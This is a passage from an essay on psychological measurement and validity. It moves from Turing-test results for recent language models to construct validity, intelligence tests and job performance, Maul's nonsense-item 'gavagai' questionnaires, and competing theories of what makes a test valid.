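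Neither successful model can be Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store 10<sup>60</sup> replies. But the results are hard to read as measurements of intelligence, because each percentage describes how one player did against another in front of a particular judge. A perfect copy of a person would score 50 percent, because the interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, so it must have shown more of what interrogators took for human traits than the humans did. The humans who played against it won only 27 percent of their games, while those who played against ELIZA won 77 percent, but nobody would say that the second group was more intelligent.

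ELIZA's result also shows how modest Turing's forecast was. Interrogators mistook ELIZA for the human in 23 percent of games, so they identified it correctly in 77 percent, only seven points above Turing's figure of 70. The coin-toss standard excludes ELIZA much more reliably, because a program that wins 23 percent of its games has practically no chance of winning at least 50 games out of 100.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it presumably did not double the model's intelligence. Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity helps explain this, because the model had the capacity to seem human even when it was not disposed to do so. But the man in Turing's game has to work out for himself how to pass as a woman, and the researchers did some of this work for the model by writing the prompt. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may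 be less able to work out how to do it.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, dealt with this problem by having the model write its own prompt. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The games were in Finnish and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that judges would do better than chance, because Finnish makes up little of models' training data. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

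Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. Under that rule, a machine can pass more easily in a small study than in a large one. With only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. The judges' reasons are more informative than the pass. About a third of the time they relied mainly on language, for example by taking a missing comma or a word like "gonna" as a sign of a person. In those cases they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they judged by personal memories, feelings and tastes.

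Other studies also suggest that people find it difficult to tell humans from machines. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a more personal form of the game, cites a two-party experiment in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games overall, but in only 60 percent when the partner was a bot. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on conversation and five other tasks, including estimating colors and detecting objects. A machine that makes human-looking errors about colors has imitated people successfully, but few would call that a sign of thought.

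### What the researchers made of it

Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In his view, the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and did not need to display their knowledge. Turing expected machines to make deliberate mistakes, but presumably hoped they would also need to do a good deal of thinking.

Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat the game as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists have used it this way with people for two decades. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns. In another, a language model knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. These cases support French's objection because they show that players can fail for reasons that have little to do with how well they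 think.

In a 2024 essay in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed that year's result for GPT-4 and compared fluent conversation with chess. Many people had expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, but IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Mitchell thought that fluent language might likewise be less conclusive evidence of general intelligence than it had seemed.

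Defenders of the machines often complain that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. In the Bayesian example, this means raising *f*, which can be reasonable. IBM's engineers could explain that Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, which gave people reason to think that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of how GPT-4.5 holds a conversation. Critics who raise *f* only because GPT-4.5 passed are assuming that it is not intelligent, while defenders who keep *f* low for the same reason are making the opposite assumption.

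## How is a test checked when there is no standard to check it against?

To know how strongly passing Turing's test indicates intelligence, we would need another way to tell which machines are intelligent. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. They can compare intelligence test scores with school marks, but a poor match may mean only that marks are a poor guide to intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed the approach that most psychologists still start from. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that tried to settle what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

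### Samples and criteria

Some tests can be checked without a theory. Suppose a teacher has taught 500 spellings this year and wants to know how many a pupil has learned. She can pick 50 at random, and if he gets 40 right, he probably knows about 400. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validation. The tester defines a universe of tasks and shows that the test is a fair sample of it. But nobody has an agreed list of all the tasks that call for intelligence, so the people who wrote the twelve-year-old girl's test decided for themselves what its 40 questions would sample.

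Criterion validation compares test scores with an outside standard. An employer who asks applicants to arrange blocks cares only whether the scores predict who will work well. This check is enough if the employer is satisfied with the standard for judging good work.

Cronbach and Meehl gave an example in which nobody should be content with checking a test against a standard. In the Bender-Gestalt test, a person copies simple figures, one of them made of dots. A psychologist suspects that people who count the dots are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. One patient didn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rated him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient was rather easygoing but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to think that straightening a blotter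 is better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. The psychologist could check the psychiatrist against some better standard, but would then have to check that standard too.

A test can replace the criterion it was first checked against. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back. They thought this reversal was legitimate, and compared it to the way thermometers took over from the sense of touch. But the reversal is justified only if other evidence shows that the test is the better guide. Otherwise, a psychologist who always sides with the test could never discover that it was wrong.

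### Intelligence tests and job performance

Outside school, the most disputed criterion for intelligence tests is job performance. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put its correlation with general mental ability at 0.51. They took the figure from Hunter's earlier analysis of US Employment Service studies that compared workers' aptitude test scores with their supervisors' ratings.

The observed correlation in jobs of medium complexity was only 0.28. Hunter raised it to allow for error in the ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. He assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which brought the correlation to about 0.36 (0.28 / √0.60). He then corrected for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores differ little, so the correlation among employees is lower than it would be among everyone who applied. Hunter estimated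 that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, rejected this last correction. In most of the studies, researchers had tested people who already had their jobs, and in the others employers never saw the scores, so no one had been hired for doing well on the test. Hiring on other grounds could have narrowed the range that much only if those grounds correlated with the test at 0.80 or more, and the highest such correlations they could find were around 0.50. They left the correction out, included jobs of every complexity, added European studies, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31.

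Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that the basis for hiring might well correlate with a test as highly as 0.90, and that it is not unusual for employers to hire 30 percent of applicants or fewer. Sackett's team answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor a correction whenever researchers have the information to make one, but that studies of current employees often do not report how they got their jobs. Sackett's team seems to have the better position, although the estimate of 0.31 is probably a little too low without the correction.

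Newer data have lowered the figure again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people.

| Estimate | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 60% |
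| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 57% |

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves. An employer tossing a coin would pick the better worker half the time. The observed correlation is also lower in the newest studies, so the argument over corrections cannot explain the whole decline. The dispute continues, with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) arguing in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* that the evidence supports using the tests to select people for jobs and courses.

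Even if everyone agreed on the figure, it would not tell us what the tests measure. In a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions. Questionnaires about applicants' past lives reach 0.38 if the employer scores them by the answers good workers tend to give. These correlations do not show that either method measures intelligence better than an intelligence test does. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, mention a study of nearly 15,000 people in which reasoning scores correlated at about 0.27 with accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target, but this does not mean that reasoning tests measure marksmanship.

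Low correlations are just as ambiguous. If a job requires little thought, even a perfect test of intelligence should predict performance badly. We need a theory of how intelligence affects work before we can say what correlation to expect.

### From a theory to predictions

Cronbach and Meehl held that, in science, saying what a thing is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The laws can be rough and statistical, such as "anxious people tend to sweat when someone threatens them". A law can connect two constructs, two observable things, or one of each. At least some of the laws must involve observable things, because otherwise no evidence could count against the theory.

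To check a test, a researcher states the network, adds the claim that the test reflects one of the network's constructs, and works out how the scores should behave if both are true. She then collects data to see whether they do.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary test, X. Suppose it correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If we want only to predict sweaty palms, there is nothing more to explain. But suppose someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. A skeptic can suggest that X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at this news. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If X measures ambition, for example, it should be less closely related to sweating when the threat is to a student's money.

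Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores on X are highest among patients diagnosed with anxiety, followed by those diagnosed with depression, people with no diagnosis, and psychopaths. Students who sweat at the threat of failing psychology also tend to sweat at the threat of failing mathematics, with a correlation of 0.60. This last result doesn't involve X, but it supports the assumption that sweating reflects a general reaction to threat rather than a dread of psychology.

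X has almost no correlation with social class, career plans or values. If X measured ambition, we would expect some, so the missing correlations are as useful as the high ones. Cronbach and Meehl thought we could then be fairly confident that X measures anxiety proneness, provided that the current theory of anxiety explains the correlations we found and doesn't predict any that we didn't find.

Cronbach and Meehl took their real example from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Psychologists had developed one of its scales to pick out psychopathic patients, but high scorers also included Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high-school dropouts, and nurses whose supervisors described them as unafraid of mental patients. No single criterion covers all these people, but Cronbach and Meehl said that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed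 all of these results. However, a trait that fits both hunters and actors might fit almost anybody, so the guesses are impressive only if clinicians make them before seeing the scores.

Other people also have to accept the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hostility that people keep to themselves, the same evidence may persuade one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not.

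### Ways to test the predictions

The simplest check is to compare groups. Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and people who stayed away scored differently on their scale of attitudes toward the church. If the two groups had scored the same, there would have been serious doubt about the scale. But a perfect split would also have been suspicious, because some people attend a church they dislike. Cronbach and Meehl would also distrust an intelligence question that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, even though older children are supposed to do better.

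Correlations between tests can lead researchers to revise the construct as well as the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and finding similarities, together with reaction time, cutting a line in half by eye, and telling apart two points on the skin. Scores on the first four tasks correlate with one another, but the other three correlate little with them or with each other. The psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. Low scorers express themselves badly, misread complicated instructions and fall for bad arguments, which seems to support this view. Then someone devises a puzzle with colored blocks and explains it entirely in mime, and its scores correlate strongly with the verbal ones. The psychologist has to give up the idea that intelligence is only skill with words.

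Researchers can also check whether people's answers to different questions in a test correlate. If dominance is a general trait, people who dominate conversations should also tend to dominate meetings, so answers to questions about the two should correlate. But answers can also correlate for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. In a test of interpreting data, students' scores depended heavily on whether they tended to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question was about. Someone who checked only whether the answers were consistent could have mistaken this habit for skill.

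Another check is to change something and see whether the scores respond as they should. Suppose coaching raises children's scores on an intelligence test. If their schoolwork improves as well, the coaching may have improved their thinking, in which case their scores should have risen. If only the scores improve, the test is partly measuring practice at taking tests. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his mazes but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the mazes were a better measure of the ability to plan. The result fits his claim, but the patients might also have done worse because the operations had made them careless or slow with a pencil.

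Finally, a tester can watch people answer. Students may get a mathematics question wrong because they misread it. A US Navy aptitude test turned out to involve two abilities, picturing movement in space and reasoning mathematically, so two recruits could get the same score for different reasons. The girl who completed ten patterns may have worked out each rule, or she may have crossed out the answers that looked odd. The psychologist can't tell which from her score of 110, but she could probably tell him if he asked.

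### How much of a score is creativity?

Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how much of the variance in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than simply conclude that the test "is valid". Testers usually can't calculate this share directly, because they would need a perfect measure of the construct, but they can sometimes set limits on it.

Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, the two share 16 percent of their variance (0.40 × 0.40). By definition, that shared variance cannot reflect creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84 percent of the variance in the test. Error in either test would hide some of the overlap, which is why Cronbach and Meehl say that *at least* 16 percent of the reliable variance is irrelevant.

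The lower limit comes from a laboratory problem in which people have to improvise a hat rack. Solving it presumably takes some creativity, although it is far from an ideal measure. If performance on the problem correlates with test scores at 0.60, the two share 36 percent of their variance, so creativity would seem to account for between 36 and 84 percent of the variance in test scores.

The floor of 36 percent holds if the test and the hat-rack problem have only creativity in common. Creativity's share of the variance in the test may then be even higher. If creativity accounts for 64 percent of the variance in solving the hat-rack problem, it must account for about 56 percent of the variance in the test to produce a correlation of 0.60 (0.36 / 0.64 ≈ 0.56). But the share can be lower than 36 percent if the two have something else in common. Suppose that persistence helps with both, is unrelated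 to creativity, and accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each. If creativity also accounts for 30 percent of each, the correlation is again 0.60 (0.30 + 0.30). Cronbach and Meehl called their estimate tentative for this reason, and hoped that more studies would narrow the range.

### When a shared method looks like a shared trait

Persistence could raise the correlation between the creativity test and the hat-rack problem because both are hard tasks that people may abandon. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score is affected in this way, depending partly on the trait the tester means to measure and partly on the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

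In this invented example, a teacher rates children's reasoning and patience. A psychologist then measures reasoning with puzzles, and patience by how long each child will wait for a larger reward. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | Reasoning, teacher | Patience, teacher | Reasoning, puzzles | Patience, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning, teacher** | (0.90) | | | |
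| **Patience, teacher** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Reasoning, puzzles** | 0.30 | 0.26 | (0.85) | |
| **Patience, waiting** | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

The teacher's ratings of reasoning and patience are both reliable, and they correlate at 0.70. The puzzles and the waiting task, which are meant to measure the same two traits, correlate at only 0.10. The teacher probably has a general opinion of each child, which affects both ratings. Someone who had only the ratings might conclude that children who reason well are usually patient.

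Campbell and Fiske required two measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate well above zero, which they called convergent validity. In the table these correlations are 0.30 for reasoning and 0.28 for patience. They should also be higher than the correlations between measures of different traits, or the measures do not distinguish the traits. The 0.30 for reasoning is only slightly above the 0.26 between puzzle scores and the teacher's rating of patience, and it is far below the 0.70 between the teacher's two ratings. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of correlations across methods, but checking this requires at least three traits.

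Real data were often no better. Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high. In a later study of 166 people, peers' ratings of their intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two correlated at 0.10. The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated equally, at 0.46, with measured intelligence and measured effort.

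Campbell and Fiske also described a test of "social intelligence" that Thorndike's son Robert had examined. Its sections on remembering faces, sense of humor and recognizing people's moods correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as highly with the matching section of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the test did not seem to measure a separate social ability.

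Deciding what counts as a method can be hard. A tendency to agree with every statement is a nuisance in a test of anxiety, but a psychologist who studies agreeable people may want to measure it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about which statistical model to use for separating traits from methods. The model closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to produce usable estimates, even from data simulated to suit it.

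Campbell and Fiske found few tables of this kind in the literature of 1959, and such checks still seem uncommon. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) argues that few researchers estimate construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He says that most articles only state vaguely that a measure has demonstrated construct validity, and that some present reliability as if it were validity. From the few studies that used several methods, he estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the variance in rating scales is valid, but this estimate does not cover tests on which people solve problems.

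Researchers who skip the check can come close to counting one thing twice without noticing, as one of Schimmack's examples shows. Checklists for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder count problems with listening and problems with organization as separate symptoms. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated children on both, and once a statistical model had removed the differences between raters, the two correlated at 0.99.

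### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Psychologists distinguish two ways a test can fall short of its construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct causes differences in the scores.

The girl's test may have both faults. It covered word meanings, digits and patterns, but not planning or learning something new over several weeks. Gottfredson's statement includes planning and quick learning in intelligence, so by that definition the test is incomplete. If the girl's family speaks another language at home, her vocabulary score will also reflect how many English words she has had the chance to hear.

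Fixing one fault can make the other worse. A tester could drop the vocabulary questions to be fairer to children who speak another language at home, but the test would then contain hardly any reasoning with words.

People who define intelligence differently will disagree about which influences on test scores are irrelevant. If persistent children score higher on an intelligence test, Burt would call this a flaw, but Thurstone might not.

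Criteria can have the same faults. A supervisor may never see everything a worker knows, and may rate people highly for being pleasant.

### Where to place the blame

Suppose we expect intelligence to predict job performance, but test scores correlate only weakly with supervisors' ratings. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly. The ratings may also be a poor measure of job performance. The prediction depended on all of these, so its failure shows only that at least one of them was wrong.

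A little arithmetic makes this clearer. If the errors in the test have nothing to do with the errors in the ratings, then:

observed correlation = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the correlation between the test and intelligence, *b* is the correlation between intelligence and job performance, and *c* is the correlation between job performance and the ratings. If *a* is 0.80 and the other two are 0.60, we will observe a correlation of about 0.29 between the test and the ratings. We would observe the same correlation if the ratings were perfect but the test were much worse (0.48 × 0.60 × 1.00), or if we had the better test and perfect ratings but intelligence mattered less at work (0.80 × 0.36 × 1.00).

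Researchers have blamed different parts of this chain for the low correlations in recent studies. Sackett and colleagues report a suggestion that manufacturing jobs have declined and teamwork has become more important, so intelligence contributes less to what employers now count as performance. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also found a steep fall in the correlations, across 649 results from four periods. They attribute the fall to employers demanding degrees, because the remaining applicants have more similar scores. Cucina and Hayes blame the supervisors' ratings. None of these explanations involves a fault in the tests, although the correlations alone don't rule one out.

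Keeping the test and changing the criterion can narrow the possibilities. When Cucina and Hayes reanalyzed some of Hunter's data, ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which people carried out tasks from their jobs. Each figure came from more than 3,000 people. Cucina and Hayes also cite a large US Army project in which ability correlated at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and at only 0.15 with a factor drawn from ratings by supervisors and peers. The army comparison is less convincing. Its proficiency measure included tests of job knowledge, so it may correlate with an ability test partly because people who are good at tests do well on both. This is less of a problem for the hands-on tests, which have less in common with an ability test. The 0.15 is also hard to interpret, because it is for what Cucina and Hayes call a "method factor",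 which may reflect the raters' general impressions more than anyone's performance.

Sackett and colleagues explain the hands-on results differently. Soldiers probably do their best when they repair a radio in front of an examiner, whereas a supervisor's rating reflects months of ordinary work, which also depends on effort. Ability should then predict the hands-on test better than it predicts the ratings, even if the ratings are accurate. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the army's proficiency measures capture only people's best efforts, because personality also predicted those measures, at about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the ratings factor.

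The hands-on results make it harder to attribute the weak correlation with ratings entirely to the ability tests. They do not establish which criterion measures job performance better. That depends partly on whether an employer cares more about what workers can do or what they usually do.

Cronbach and Meehl allowed a test maker to blame the theory for a failed prediction, but only if he then proposed a better one and tested it on new data. Anyone who now says that intelligence mainly affects what people can do at their best has changed the theory in this way. Researchers could test the new theory by measuring the same workers at their best and over several ordinary months, using hands-on tasks and supervisors' ratings in both cases.

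## Can a test pass every check and still measure nothing?

Sackett's team and its critics disagree about how well ability tests predict job performance, but both assume that the tests measure some ability. In 2017 Andrew Maul, who studies psychological measurement, published three studies of whether the usual checks would expose a test that measured nothing. People answered meaningless questions, and the results looked about as good as those for a well-made questionnaire.

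### Questions about gavagai

Maul took a questionnaire by the psychologist Carol Dweck that asks people whether they think intelligence can change. He replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a nonsense word from a thought experiment by the philosopher Willard Quine. People said how far they agreed with eight statements. In four of them gavagai could change, as in "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are", and in the other four it was more or less fixed.

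In the second study, the statements were scrambled Latin placeholder text. The third study had no statements, only item numbers.

Maul then ran the checks that psychologists usually run on a new questionnaire. One is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. If the answers to eight questions correlate at 0.56 on average, alpha is (8 × 0.56) / (1 + 7 × 0.56), or about 0.91. Another is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of latent variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the answers. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) summarizes what he found.

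| What people responded to | Alpha | Factors | Share of the answers' common variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about gavagai | 0.91 | Two, correlated at 0.42 | 99% |
| Scrambled Latin | 0.96 | One | 92% |
| Item numbers only | 0.96 | One | 98% |

The third check was to correlate the scores with other measures. Among the 400 people in the first study, gavagai scores correlated at 0.41 with scores on Dweck's original questionnaire and at 0.09 with each of two personality traits, agreeableness and openness. The correlations with personality were statistically significant, but each trait shared less than 1 percent of its variance with the gavagai scores. Maul concluded that researchers should expect results like these from almost any survey and should not treat them as evidence that a questionnaire is valid.

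### What people were answering

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that this goes too far. Suppose each person picks an answer to the first blank question at random and repeats it for the rest. Answers to any two questions will then correlate perfectly, alpha will be 1.00, and a single factor will explain all the variation. The same happens, less perfectly, whenever all the questions are in effect the same question. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been much more surprised to see such results from questions drawn at random from different questionnaires. Arias's team later tried seven questions that another researcher had chosen because they were almost unrelated, and found no factor at all. So the checks can detect a mixture of unrelated questions, but meaningless questions can still pass.

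Mari (2017), in *Can formal methods provide (necessary and) sufficient conditions for measurement?*, blamed Maul's instructions, which asked people for their gut feelings and said there were no right or wrong answers. Mari wondered what would have happened if people had been able to choose "don't know". He works mainly on physical measurement, where he thought this could not happen. A questionnaire works only if people understand the questions, and measuring the length of a table has no such requirement.

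It is also possible that many people thought they understood. Arias and colleagues gave 610 people the gavagai questionnaire, then Dweck's original, and then asked whether they had given "gavagai" any meaning.

| What people took "gavagai" to mean | Share of people | Alpha | Correlation with Dweck's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
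| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The questionnaire would have looked poor if everyone had answered like the people in the last row. Many of them seem to have given similar answers to opposite statements, and one wrote, "I responded all yes". The 0.94 in the first row may be a little too high, because people who noticed that they had answered both questionnaires the same way could have decided afterward that gavagai must have meant intelligence. But this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

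Maul recruited his respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where careless answers are a serious problem. Kay (2025) gave workers there pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", and more than 96 percent of the pairs correlated positively when they should have correlated negatively. But carelessness cannot fully explain Maul's results, because Arias's team got much the same results on Prolific, a different service where most of Kay's pairs did correlate negatively.

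Scrambled Latin is harder to explain, since few people would bother to invent a meaning for every line. In a second study, Arias's team asked 548 people how well invented adjectives like "cethonit" and "wirington" described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, better than it fitted the same people's answers to a real extraversion questionnaire.

The researchers then compared this model with one that sorts people into separate types. Three types fitted the answers about the invented adjectives even better, despite a penalty for the more complicated model. About half the people scattered their answers, 41 percent mostly rated the words very inaccurate, and 8 percent stayed near the middle of the scale. When some people give low answers throughout and others give middling ones, any two questions will correlate, so the mixture looked like a single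 trait that people have in different amounts. For extraversion, the single factor fitted better than any division into types. The comparison distinguished the nonsense from the real questionnaire, which alpha and the fit of the factor model had failed to do.

### The checks nobody ran

Maul's three checks all rely on questionnaire ratings. He did not measure anything by a second method, as Campbell and Fiske recommended, or alter something to see whether the scores would change. He also did not predict which groups would score highest, and it is hard to see how he could have, because nobody has a theory of gavagai. Arias's team learned the most from asking people what they had been thinking.

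Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that high internal consistency, such as these high alphas indicate, "may lower validity". They said it counts in a test's favor only if the theory of the trait implies that the answers should agree. Replacing golf with a second sprint would have made the sports committee's test more consistent but less valid.

Maul's method would not work nearly as well on a test with right and wrong answers. If the psychologist gave the girl and her classmates forty multiple-choice questions in scrambled Latin, each with four options, and marked them with an arbitrary key, the children could only guess. Those who got one question right would be almost no more likely than the others to get the next one right, so alpha would be close to zero. The reliability of a real intelligence test is therefore better evidence that it measures something than Maul's alphas were, though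 not necessarily that it measures intelligence.

### A place in a network

Nearly everyone agrees that the gavagai questionnaire does not measure gavagai. Psychologists disagree about why, because they have different accounts of what makes a validity claim true.

For Cronbach and Meehl, the network of laws also gives the construct its meaning, so we will be able to say what anxiety is once we know all the laws that involve it. A psychologist therefore doesn't need a full definition before she starts testing, but she needs enough of a network to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Schimmack defends their approach but also wants a clear definition that does not depend on the test, because otherwise the test measures only "whatever the measure is measuring".

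On this account, validation of the gavagai questionnaire hasn't begun. Its correlation of 0.41 with Dweck's questionnaire doesn't help, because no theory of gavagai predicted it. Someone could suggest afterward that people who think one thing about themselves can change tend to think other things can too. That may well be true, but it is a theory about people's belief in change, and Cronbach and Meehl would want new data before accepting it.

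A network can be wrong. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston. A chemist could have measured the phlogiston in a material by how much of it burned away, and his results would have agreed with a good deal of the accepted theory. But phlogiston does not exist. Cronbach and Meehl's answer was that researchers can only adopt a construct, never prove it correct. They were describing when it is reasonable to accept a test, and it may have been reasonable to accept this one. But we still need to know what would make it true that a test measures its construct.

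Psychology also has few laws from which to build a network. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, called construct validity a "black hole" into which psychologists drop every hard question about a test. He pointed out that no physicist is still working out whether meter sticks measure length. Lee Anna Clark, who has developed several psychological tests, replied that validating a measure of intelligence is very different from validating a measure of length. Haig (2023), in *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, would abandon the networks and have psychologists judge their theories by how well they explain things.

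### An argument for each use

The influential testing theorist Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from scores and the ways they use them. In a comment on Borsboom's paper, Kane (2006) proposed that testers spell out each inference and decision they want to base on a score, then evaluate each one.

Suppose the girl's school moves her to a harder class because she scored 110. The school is assuming that she would get a similar score on another day, that she would do about as well on similar tasks outside the test, that such tasks matter in the harder class, and that she will be better off there. A retest could support the first assumption but not the last. None of these assumptions requires a definition of intelligence. If the psychologist also tells the girl's parents that 110 reflects their daughter's intelligence, she has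 to explain what she means by intelligence and give evidence for the claim.

Whether the gavagai questionnaire is valid then depends on what someone wants to do with it. The scores would support a rough prediction of how people will answer Dweck's questionnaire, but not any conclusion about how gavagai a person is. Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, agreed with much of Maul's paper but thought that Maul's description of validation as an attempt to prove a theory false leaves out what the scores are for.

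A critic can object that this changes the subject. An employer might have excellent evidence for hiring people by a questionnaire about their pasts, and still have no idea what the questionnaire measures. Kane answers that a claim to measure something also needs evidence. He allows testers to define a score purely by the procedure that produces it, provided that they don't "slide any theoretical claims in under the radar". Someone does that if they define intelligence as a score on one test, and then talk about the score as if it meant intelligence in the ordinary sense. Kane's answer deals well with the complaint about the employer, but it doesn't help with phlogiston, because a chemist could have argued carefully from the best evidence of his day and still been measuring nothing.

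### A cause of the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it, or invalid even when all the evidence seems to favor it, as the phlogiston test was from the start.

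This account doesn't require a complete definition in advance, but we must know which attribute we mean. Borsboom thinks test makers should also have at least a rough idea of how that attribute produces the answers, and he complained that they often have none. The Implicit Association Test, for example, is supposed to measure unconscious racial preferences by how quickly people sort faces and words into categories. More than 420 papers had cited it by 2006. According to Borsboom, it took eight years for anyone to publish a detailed model of how its scores might arise, and that analysis suggested the scoring was faulty.

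On the causal account, the questionnaire does not measure beliefs about gavagai, because people have no such beliefs that could have caused differences in the scores. But as Rhemtulla and colleagues point out, something else psychological may well have caused them. In Arias's study, 77 people took the word to mean intelligence, and their beliefs about intelligence presumably affected their answers. For them, the questionnaire may have been a good measure of those beliefs. For the 114 people who gave the word no meaning, it mostly measured how they use a rating scale. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct it is meant to measure. The problem with gavagai is the construct, so a better questionnaire would not fix it.

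Kane objected that psychologists can't begin with a causal explanation of test performance, since it comes near the end of a research program. That is true of intelligence, which has no agreed theory. But it does not refute the causal account, because we can know what would make a claim true without being able to find out whether it is.

A more serious problem for the account is that its two conditions seem too easy to meet. The girl may have lost a few points because she slept badly. Sleep exists, and differences in how much children sleep cause differences in their scores, so by this account an intelligence test is a valid measure of sleep. The natural fix is to require that the attribute account for a large share of the differences in scores. Validity would then come in degrees, as Cronbach and Meehl said it did, but Borsboom had treated talk of degrees as part of the mystification. Accepting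 degrees of validity still seems better than calling an intelligence test a valid measure of sleep.

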